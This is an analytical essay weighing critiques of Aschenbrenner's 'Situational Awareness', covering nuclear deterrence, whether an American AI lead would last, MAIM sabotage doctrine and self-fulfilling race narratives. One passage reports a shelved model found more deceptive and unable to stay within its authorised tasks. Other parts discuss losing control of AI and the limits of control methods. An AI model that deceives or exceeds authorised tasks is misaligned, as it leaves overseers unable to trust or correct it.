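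To escape this, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely even with superintelligence, which he deliberately includes in the term "AGI".

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make a strike harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If submarines became easy to find at sea, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, far from American ships.

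A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and no amount of intelligence can predict random changes. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Aschenbrenner imagines mouse-sized drones approaching missile launchers undetected, but a president who relied on them would be risking American cities on a weapon never tested against a real nuclear arsenal.

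Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If they can assume it has any power the laws of physics allow, he argues, no defence is good enough and there is little left to discuss. He adds that racing for such powers would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

Fearon's case is strong because a few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack, but it is weaker on timing. Countermeasures take time to build, and Fearon accepts that the pace would depend on politics and organisation. In a fast intelligence explosion, China might have only months. He also concedes that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional forces for a while. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could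 disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

Even without nuclear weapons, a small lead might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean a one-level lead would ever give a country control over its rival. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that countries have rarely turned earlier general-purpose technologies into military dominance quickly. An army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than AI software.

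If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed China would not have to accept American terms, so it would have much less reason to take Aschenbrenner's deal. America could also survive falling behind, so it could slow down for safety without first building a two-year lead. Racing is most useful if superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage, but that is also when China would have the most reason to stop America from getting it.

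### Could America keep its lead?

Aschenbrenner himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt that a lead would last. He thinks China could use stolen secrets, though some people argue it would lack the developers' practical know-how. Chinese engineers already know how to train large models, he writes, and somebody could explain the missing algorithms "in a one-hour call". He wants to lock down the labs for this reason.

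A lockdown would take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a lab at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and they think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise the companies to level four or five. Until the companies reach those levels, such a state could steal a finished model and develop it further.

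A rival can catch up without stealing anything by paying for access to a better model, like any other customer, and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Following may also be cheaper than leading, because each further improvement costs more as a company adds computing power and data. The leader therefore has to spend more and more to stay the same distance ahead.

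Strict security has its own drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman point out that constant surveillance might deter the most talented researchers, and that concentrating a project in a few secure places makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Strict security can also fail, as it did when key information from the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

A lead could still last. A stolen model is a copy of the leader's model at the time of the theft, and the thief still needs chips to run it. If AI systems begin to improve their own algorithms, the copy could soon be out of date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might produce a large lead, as long as each round of improvement isn't much harder than the last. But they argue that very fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

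In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large was in the same class as GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be wider. Even so, America's lead looks closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years, and a six-month pause might use up all of it.

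A lead depends on chips as well as on the quality of the best model. A country with more chips can run more copies of its models and more experiments, which would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. But the American government has repeatedly loosened the export controls that protect its advantage in chips. Rendall and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the government has allowed into China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

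### Would the leader slow down?

A lead gives America the option of slowing down, but somebody still has to decide to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on that decision with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the level of AI that a developer could handle safely at a given time, which safety research raises, with the level it has actually reached, which capabilities research raises. Tests can show that the developer's AI is about to pass the safe level, but that achieves little if the developer cannot stop.

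Much safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities, depends on someone being able to hold back. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models also depend on this, because they only work up to a certain level of capability. A race that doubled the pace of development would also halve the time researchers have to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A pause could restore the lost time, but only if the leader takes it.

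In 2026 the two leading American companies provided evidence on each side. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. So a leading company was willing to give up a launch over poor alignment while its competitors were still releasing models.

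The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one. Aschenbrenner's pause would require a much larger sacrifice than withholding a worse model and building a replacement, because work on stronger models would have to stop for months.

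Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a country that uses its lead to buy time for safety has to stop while its rival continues. Anthropic had promised similar restraint, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision.

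Anthropic's decision is probably the better guide to how a leader would behave, since it concerns whether to stop at all, not when to launch a product. But neither case shows what a whole country would do. Both companies' closest competitors are American, so a company that stopped would fall behind them whatever China did. Aschenbrenner expects the government to absorb the labs into one national project, which would not face this domestic competition.

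However, the government would have to give the order for a national project to slow down. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal. But they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. The administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and promised to remove regulatory barriers.

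A government that did care might still press on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the November statement about Anthropic. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

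Even a cautious government would need to know how far ahead it was before using its lead to pause for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If a president's advisers think America is a year ahead, but the president cannot rule out a lead of only two months, he or she may not dare to pause development for six months.

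### Would China wait?

A lead also gives the country that is behind a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that America could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held:

1. America's nuclear-armed rivals have not understood what superintelligence could do. But in that case they are not racing, and America has no need to race either.
2. America can hide how close it is. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because China could watch the project's energy use, supply chains, buildings and staff.
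3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that an attack is not worth the risk. This requires a very close race, which leaves no time for safety.

Aschenbrenner's plan deliberately rules out the third condition, because he wants China to know that it has lost. His demand for better security makes the problem worse. China has less reason to attack if its spies can steal American research and help it keep up, so stopping them may leave force as its only way to close the gap.

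Katzke and Futerman think China might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that America would not respond with its full nuclear force. They do not expect China to begin with an all-out nuclear attack, which would be suicidal. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war.

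Aschenbrenner also sees this danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", at least initially. He explains in a note that there will be only a short time before the leader pulls away for good. Rivals will have a strong incentive to disable the computers running the leader's superintelligence until it has been used to build something like an impenetrable missile defence.

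If America paused for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, China would have six more months in which it could see that it was losing and still do something about it. The pause might also reassure China, but only if Chinese leaders could see that it was real and believed it would last.

The deal is meant to remove the reason to attack, but China would have to trust it. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies a theory Fearon published in 1995. War is destructive, so two rational states should usually prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. One of the main reasons they may fail to reach one is that neither can guarantee it will keep its promises. If America is about to become overwhelmingly powerful, it can promise now not to interfere in China and break that promise once China can no longer resist, so China might prefer to fight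 while it still has a chance.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make promises they could not break. That would solve the problem if the technology existed before the deal. Fearon's later work offers another possible solution. If China's nuclear weapons would still protect it from an America with superintelligence, China has less to fear from a broken promise and less reason to attack, though America also has less reason to race.

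There are good reasons to doubt that China would start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still only theoretical, and that many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop apparently harmless research. They are less confident that neither would attack if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and it could already come into conflict with China over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

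In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND observes that fear alone does not cause a war, because a government also has to decide that attacking is a good idea. He thinks leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to AGI matter more than how close it really is. A false report of an American breakthrough might therefore be as dangerous as a true one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

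Hendrycks and colleagues agree that China would not stand by while America ran a Manhattan Project for AI, and they want to base a strategy on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety argues in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that builds superintelligence will either control it and threaten its rivals, or lose control and threaten everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases. They could begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would rush to build superintelligence.

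MAIM is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants the United States to gain a large lead before its rivals can interfere, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop any country from getting that far ahead. If it worked, it would allow more time for safety without any country having to win the race.

David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Abecassis compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international ban on developing more advanced AI and wrote that its members should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. Abecassis says such a threat assumes that other countries can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that interrupting it would prevent AI that is smarter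 than humans. He argues that MAIM needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

He also doubts that powerful states would have enough foresight to consider drastic action against a rival that was racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, disagree, because they expect national security officials to understand the stakes. They argue that if a country let AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human oversight, even its allies would have good reason to be alarmed, because they too could suffer if the country lost control of those systems.

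In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher raises the more practical objection that the threat of attack is not credible. Neither China nor America could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

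Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take MAIM more seriously, but expect it to work only for a time. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a country could build dangerous AI without a large data centre that its rivals could find. Better defences might also make cyberattacks useless and leave missiles as the only threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed the enemy was training a forbidden model there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether MAIM would be more likely to end in nuclear war than an ordinary AI race.

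These doubts about sabotage partly support Aschenbrenner's argument. If China cannot do much damage to American AI with anything short of nuclear weapons, it may have to accept a long American lead. But its leaders would have to reach that conclusion calmly while believing their country was about to lose its independence for good. A deliberate attack seems unlikely as long as few leaders take superintelligence seriously. The risk rises as the lead grows and becomes easier to see, which is also when Aschenbrenner wants to slow down and start negotiating.

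### What would America do with its victory?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern challenges supporters of the race to explain what they would do if China did wait and America reached AGI a year or two ahead. Once America showed that AGI was possible, other countries would rush to build their own, and could copy or steal from the first one. America could try to cripple China's AI programme by hacking it, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest at the time. He doesn't count asking the AGIs for a better idea as a plan, because America might be unwilling to carry out their workable suggestions.

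Gwern's precedent is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Hitler and continued after it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious projects. America then had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan for preserving it was to destroy Moscow before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Gwern thinks this could have worked in theory, but no American government was ever going to do it. By building the bomb, America made sure that everyone else would want one, and it had no acceptable way to stop them.

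America offered a deal while it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused and continued its own programme.

Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence helps its owner build still better AI, whereas owning a few atomic bombs did not give a country a lead of years on the next weapon. He also thinks America could disarm a rival without heavy losses, which would make its threats more believable than von Neumann's. Gwern's comparison is therefore weaker if the first AGI sets off an intelligence explosion than if progress stays gradual. But if Aschenbrenner relies on the explosion, he also has to accept the greater dangers of war and loss of control that come with it.

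Aschenbrenner's preferred precedent, the nuclear non-proliferation regime, does not fit his timetable well. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, almost twenty years after the American monopoly had ended. The agreement came from two armed rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which had won. As Fearon writes, they had come to see a common interest in keeping the bomb from others.

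Rendall and colleagues assessed Aschenbrenner's plan in October 2026 and could not see clearly how it would work. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules or, failing that, disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They call this "a tall order". Aschenbrenner does not propose overthrowing any government. He would have America promise to leave China alone, but he does not say what it would do if China turned the offer down.

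## How could an essay about a race help to cause one?

Aschenbrenner's plan makes sense only if China is going to race, and he writes as though that were nearly certain. Futerman's main objection is that writing this way makes China more likely to race.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it true. His example was a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because enough customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money at once. Afterwards, the rumour seems to have been right. For "Situational Awareness" to become a self-fulfilling prophecy, six things would have to happen in turn.

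| Step | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| 1. An insider writes that a race is inevitable. | The text, which anyone can read |
| 2. Officials adopt his view of AI. | Speeches or memos that use his arguments, from officials who thought differently before |
| 3. Policy changes. | Spending, laws or export rules that the government would not have adopted anyway |
| 4. China's leaders read the words and the policy as a threat. | Chinese speeches or documents that give them as a reason for alarm |
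| 5. China speeds up. | New work on superintelligence that began afterwards and that commercial demand does not explain |
| 6. The forecast looks confirmed. | American officials who cite China's effort as proof that the race was always coming |

A chain this long can easily fail at some step. If each of the last five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, and an essay could do harm without completing the chain, for instance by persuading America to race against a rival that never responded. But the order of events alone is weak evidence that an essay caused them. America began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before Aschenbrenner published, so some of what looks like his influence may be the continuation of older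 policy.

Whether beliefs can start a race also depends on what each side stands to gain. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, if a lone victory is worth 8, America should hold back once it is more than 33% confident that China will. A president who puts that chance at 40% holds back. If an essay lowers that estimate to 30%, the president races. China's leaders can make the same calculation about America. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it expects the other to do, so an essay could bring the race forward but not cause it. Aschenbrenner's best defence against the charge is therefore his claim about incentives.

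### Futerman's case

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman calls "Situational Awareness" "performative", though Aschenbrenner presents it as descriptive. A performative statement helps to create what it states, as a declaration of war does. Aschenbrenner treats national competition over superintelligence as a fact that officials will soon notice. Futerman thinks officials can still choose whether to compete, and that Aschenbrenner is urging them to do so.

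Futerman relies on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In this theory, nothing is a security issue by nature. Somebody with enough authority has to declare that a danger threatens the survival of something, usually a state, and an audience has to accept the claim. Measures that would normally be unacceptable then become legitimate. Futerman's examples include the Covid lockdowns and the detention without trial of suspected Islamist terrorists. He points out that white nationalist terrorism never led to the same surveillance in the United States as Islamist terrorism did.

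Futerman also imagines a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, its neighbour could plausibly bomb the launch site, even though fewer people had died. The example supports his argument less than he wants, because a missile attack is deliberate and another may follow. He accepts that material facts make some issues easier to securitise, but thinks the declaration decides whether they are securitised. One commenter, Charlie Harrison, suggested that military and economic incentives might matter at least as much as what people say about AGI.

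Futerman counts words in "Situational Awareness" to show which danger Aschenbrenner emphasises. He finds "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner also writes that he worries most about an adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner considers China the main threat, whereas a safety advocate would worry more about the explosion itself.

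The count is fair evidence of emphasis, but it does not measure effect. By Futerman's own theory, an issue becomes a security issue only when the audience agrees, and he admits that it was unclear how seriously people outside the safety community took Aschenbrenner. An article in The Economist about "Situational Awareness" did not name Aschenbrenner.

Futerman worries anyway because communities of experts have previously changed how governments see dangers such as nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. Aschenbrenner compares his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who helped bring about the American atomic bomb. Futerman finds the comparison unfortunate because Szilard and Oppenheimer later campaigned for safety and failed, while Teller wanted bigger bombs. In the 1980s, Futerman writes, Teller also helped get false claims about Soviet capabilities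 accepted in Washington.

If officials adopt Aschenbrenner's view, Futerman expects them to lose options. Most technologies go through ordinary politics, in which people with different values weigh benefits against drawbacks. That process could produce better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of powerful models. Once a government believes its survival depends on AI supremacy, it will find a pause or a joint international project much harder to consider, and it may start racing even if it has no real competitor.

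Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner's view of AI could leave less time before AGI arrives. If AGI costs ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expects, only an enormous government programme could pay for it, and no government would pay unless it thought national survival was at stake. Without that belief, AGI would arrive later. States would also lose little by pausing, since they would only be giving up something expensive and dangerous that they had not planned to buy. This argument fails if companies can pay for AGI themselves, and AI has advanced quickly since 2024 without the government project that Aschenbrenner wanted.

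### Securing the nation or securing humanity

Futerman's historical evidence comes from Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations. Sears died in 2023, the day after presenting a paper on why states fail to treat dangers to humanity as matters of security (*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*). In *Existential security* (2020), he had proposed a kind of security policy that would protect humankind as a whole, partly through mutual restraint between states.

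Sears's doctoral thesis compared two ways governments can respond to a danger that could destroy civilisation. They can treat it as a threat to the nation, which leads them to military force, deterrence and the balance of power, or as a threat to all of humanity, which leads them to restrain one another and accept limits on their sovereignty. Futerman reports that in every major failure Sears studied, the great powers had put the nation first.

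*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute from a colleague at Cambridge, lists some of Sears's cases. The great powers agreed to take extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter. They did not agree on international control of atomic energy, abolishing nuclear weapons, climate change or AI.

Atomic energy is the case closest to Aschenbrenner's subject. Futerman says the Baruch Plan failed partly because both sides saw the bomb as a matter of national survival. The Soviet Union would not promise to stop building a bomb while America still had its own. He sees some hope for superintelligence because nobody has one yet, so nobody would have to give one up. He adds that drafting and negotiating the plan took only a year.

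A more recent history, the journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), builds on Sears's work and makes the cause harder to identify. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some for a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right, gentler language from America might have changed little. The journal article also gives a reason for Futerman's sense of urgency. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, so much depends on it that it is hard to remove.

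Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which is the sort of cheating that Aschenbrenner expects. Belfield suggests the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great powers cooperating, and this example suits Futerman's argument well. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences that might have let one of them attack the other without fear of retaliation, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

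A more general problem with Futerman's reading of these cases is that the language of common survival may have succeeded in some of them because the incentives already favoured it. States may find it easiest to treat a danger as everyone's problem when cheating would gain them little. For example, companies found substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no country could win a war by keeping the old ones. If Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence can do, the incentives around it look more like those around nuclear weapons.

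### Dangerous or wrong?

Stephen Clare made a similar point in the comments on Futerman's post. He thought Futerman had described a choice between two stories and left out the incentives that might make one of them true. Aschenbrenner claims that a treaty would be unstable and that a Western lead would better protect free expression and political experimentation. Clare wrote that these are claims about the world, so a critic has to show that they are wrong.

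Futerman admitted that he had missed the paragraph in which Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", though he still thought the claim needed a much better defence. He argued that states that mainly want to be safe may be able to keep a stable agreement. He conceded that his argument would not convince someone who was sure that cooperation is very hard, alignment is fairly easy and an American lead is the most important thing. Clare thought Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation, but he wanted Futerman to compare the dangers of securitisation with those of seeking an agreement, which might also fail or help to entrench authoritarian governments.

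Other readers argued about the essay's tone. One accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but felt that he was writing to make a story about the world come true. The reader pointed to his talk of a small circle who understood what was coming, his hints about investment profits and his use of the word "inevitable". Another replied that nearly all of these were factual claims, and that nobody should object to a writer making them if they were true. The first reader answered by imagining someone who asks a trading firm about its finances and is told only how clever its staff are and how rich he could become. Those answers might all be true without addressing his question.

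A true warning can also alarm a rival. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that if Aschenbrenner was right about everything, publishing was very dangerous, because Beijing might act on the essay faster and more competently than Washington. The same worry applies to safety advocates, since Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* also tells readers that AGI may be close and enormously powerful. But Tegmark gives a Chinese official a reason to fear the technology, whereas Aschenbrenner writes that the United States must win, which could make the official fear the United States. Amodei's plan to withhold chips from China and promote democracy could also provoke that fear.

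### Would China take its cue from America?

Aschenbrenner knew he was taking this risk. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview about the essay, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had told the whole world about AGI if he was worried that China would realize its importance. Aschenbrenner called it "a tough trade-off" and agreed that people in China would read him. But he thought the secret was largely out. He had held similar views a year earlier but might not have published them then, because fewer people were thinking seriously about AGI. He also wanted a national project, which would need broad support from both American parties. He hoped more people would read him in America and allied countries than in China.

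He partly concedes Futerman's point with his last reason. The essay describes the national project as something that is going to happen, but in the interview he describes it as needing a public campaign that includes the essay.

Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he was very uncertain how seriously China was taking AGI. He repeated a story about a Chinese researcher at a conference who said he was the most senior person the authorities would let travel to such events. Aschenbrenner called this "a kind of classic Eastern Bloc move", then added that he didn't know whether the story was true. When information is this scarce, people can read a lot into an anecdote. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would have clearer evidence, since Aschenbrenner states them outright.

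Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, worries that the essay will persuade officials in Washington to see AI mainly as a matter of national security, and that China will then copy them. He thinks it matters little how many Chinese people read the essay itself. Political scientists distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which officials work out which policy would best achieve their goal, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what others in their position are doing. Hanania believes governments often follow the second, and that China in particular takes many of its ideas from the West. He cites communism, the market reforms after Mao, and the one-child policy, which he traces to Western fears of overpopulation.

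Hanania's main example is biotechnology. China's policy on genetic enhancement is stricter than America's, though some American supporters of enhancement warned that China would soon be creating superior babies. When He Jiankui made the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists objected and China sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thinks China would probably have seen enhancement as an opportunity if Western governments had spent the previous twenty years discussing it as a security issue.

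Nobody can test that guess, and Hanania's examples do not all support it. The students who protested in Tiananmen Square had also taken an idea from the West, democracy, and their government crushed them. China was also interested in AI without prompting from an American essay, and had published a national plan for the technology in 2017. But Hanania doubts only that China would have put superintelligence near the top of its priorities without a cue from America. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, as Aschenbrenner expected, China might not have had time to recognise its importance and start a crash programme by itself. In that case, it could have been sensible for America to keep quiet. Hanania would have tightened security at the labs without drawing much attention to it.

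He was also more hopeful than most people about an agreement to slow down. If Chinese officials tend to copy American ones, they might copy American caution as well.

### Treating the rival's choice as fixed

Mowshowitz traces the problem to Aschenbrenner's reasoning. Much of the essay, he writes, follows causal decision theory, in which a person compares what each available action would cause. Applied to a race, this often means taking the rival's decision as given. An American official who assumes China will race whatever America does concludes that America should race too, and a Chinese official who reasons the same way about America reaches the same conclusion. Both assumptions then prove correct, without either official having asked whether this way of thinking caused the race.

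He prefers functional decision theory, in which a person asks which method of deciding would have the best results, given that others may be using the same method. Two governments that knew they reasoned alike could each see that the other would match a decision to race, and so both could hold back.

This is a lot to expect of governments, which cannot inspect each other's reasoning and may not think alike. But Mowshowitz's objection does not need an unusual decision theory. China sees America's speeches and budgets before it makes its next decision, so even a causal reasoner should account for their effect on that decision.

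Mowshowitz thinks cooperation is unlikely to succeed. He put the chance that no good deal exists at about 60%, and raised it to 80% after allowing that one of the governments might fail to recognise a good deal. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he adds that if cooperation proves impossible, the reason is more likely to be America's unwillingness than China's.

Mowshowitz also doubts that officials will react as Aschenbrenner predicts. By February 2020 some people could see what Covid would do, but the American government didn't act until it was too late. Mowshowitz thinks governments could be just as slow to notice superintelligence, and put the chance that both governments will notice in time at 70% at most. If they don't, the self-fulfilling chain stops at the second step, but the essay will also have failed as a warning.

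Officials who start to take superintelligence seriously may come away with a simpler message than Aschenbrenner intended. After discussing a draft of his reply with Aschenbrenner, Mowshowitz concluded that the essay was easy to misread. A hurried reader might remember the argument that America has to win but forget that a long lead is meant to avoid a close race.

### The missile gap

The United States has built up its forces before in response to a rival's lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.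 In September 1961, after American satellites photographed Soviet territory, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw America's missile build-up, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also said that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. His account is unusually direct evidence that a false belief can change policy and that a rival may respond. But he was guessing at Soviet motives, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given Moscow another reason to want more missiles.

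The analogy with AI is weak in several places. The United States and the Soviet Union were already in an arms race by 1957, so the missile gap enlarged an existing contest, whereas Futerman fears that Aschenbrenner could help to start one. The missile warnings also came from intelligence agencies and a future president, who had far more influence over policy than a young investor who published his essay online. Aschenbrenner also thought America was ahead and could lose its lead, not that it was already behind.

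Missiles also have no commercial use, so a government that ordered 1,000 of them was preparing for war. Companies build AI data centres to serve customers, and would build many of them without any rivalry between states. This makes it harder to tell whether fear has made either country move faster. False alarms are also harder to correct, because satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether anyone inside is working on superintelligence.

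The missile gap therefore makes Futerman's mechanism believable, but it does not show that "Situational Awareness" started it. The essay clearly moved some readers. One commenter told Futerman that it had pushed him strongly towards a national security approach, and that Futerman's reply had left him "a little chastened". But he was not a government official, and Dubach found that by May 2026 Washington had either failed to fulfil most of Aschenbrenner's political recommendations or moved the other way. To show that the later steps happened, Futerman would need evidence that American words or policy led China to speed up when it otherwise would not have.

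## Was China racing to superintelligence?

People who say that China is racing may mean that it competes with the United States in AI, that it wants AGI, or that the Chinese state is hurrying to build superintelligence so that it can dominate the world. Nobody in this dispute doubts that China competes, and the heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. The argument for an American sprint depends on the third claim, which is much harder to support.

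"Situational Awareness" did not claim that China was already racing to superintelligence in 2024. Aschenbrenner's premise depended on the Communist Party coming to take AGI seriously, and he noted that American companies had bet far more on AI than anyone in China had. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He acknowledged that Chinese leaders might prove incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the Party and stifle it. But he expected them to take notice as AI began to automate programming and American companies built trillion-dollar computing clusters.

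Evidence that China was not racing in 2024 therefore doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, though it does count against people who presented the forecast as fact.

### The case that the race was an American story

One of those people was Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely checked this against the commission's report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, and wrote in Obsolete that he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America build it. The report also referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and defined AGI both as matching human ability and as surpassing the smartest people at everything. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

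Lovely also examined the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which American hawks often cite because it aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry, or about $190 billion in today's money by Lovely's estimate. He found a commercial forecast of $827 billion for the world market in 2030, so China was planning for less than a quarter of it. A government that expected AGI to transform the world economy would presumably have aimed higher.

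This shows that the commission made its claim without evidence, but such evidence may still have existed. Lovely said he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders thought after ChatGPT was released.

Commenting on Lovely's article, Gwern cited a more recent source, the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, who had just returned from meetings with investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. Gwern gave his account weight because Hsu had predicted for years that China would overtake the West. In Gwern's summary, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. Chinese leaders were more worried about chips, Taiwan and an ageing population, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without clear approval from the top. If the Americans did build something important, China would copy it within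 a few years and sell it more cheaply.

Hsu's own words only partly support this summary. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* quotes a transcript in which he reports "quiet confidence" that China will not fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence. He adds that the government has national plans to build the data centres and make the chips. He is describing a country that expects to keep up, which is less reassuring than one with no interest in racing.

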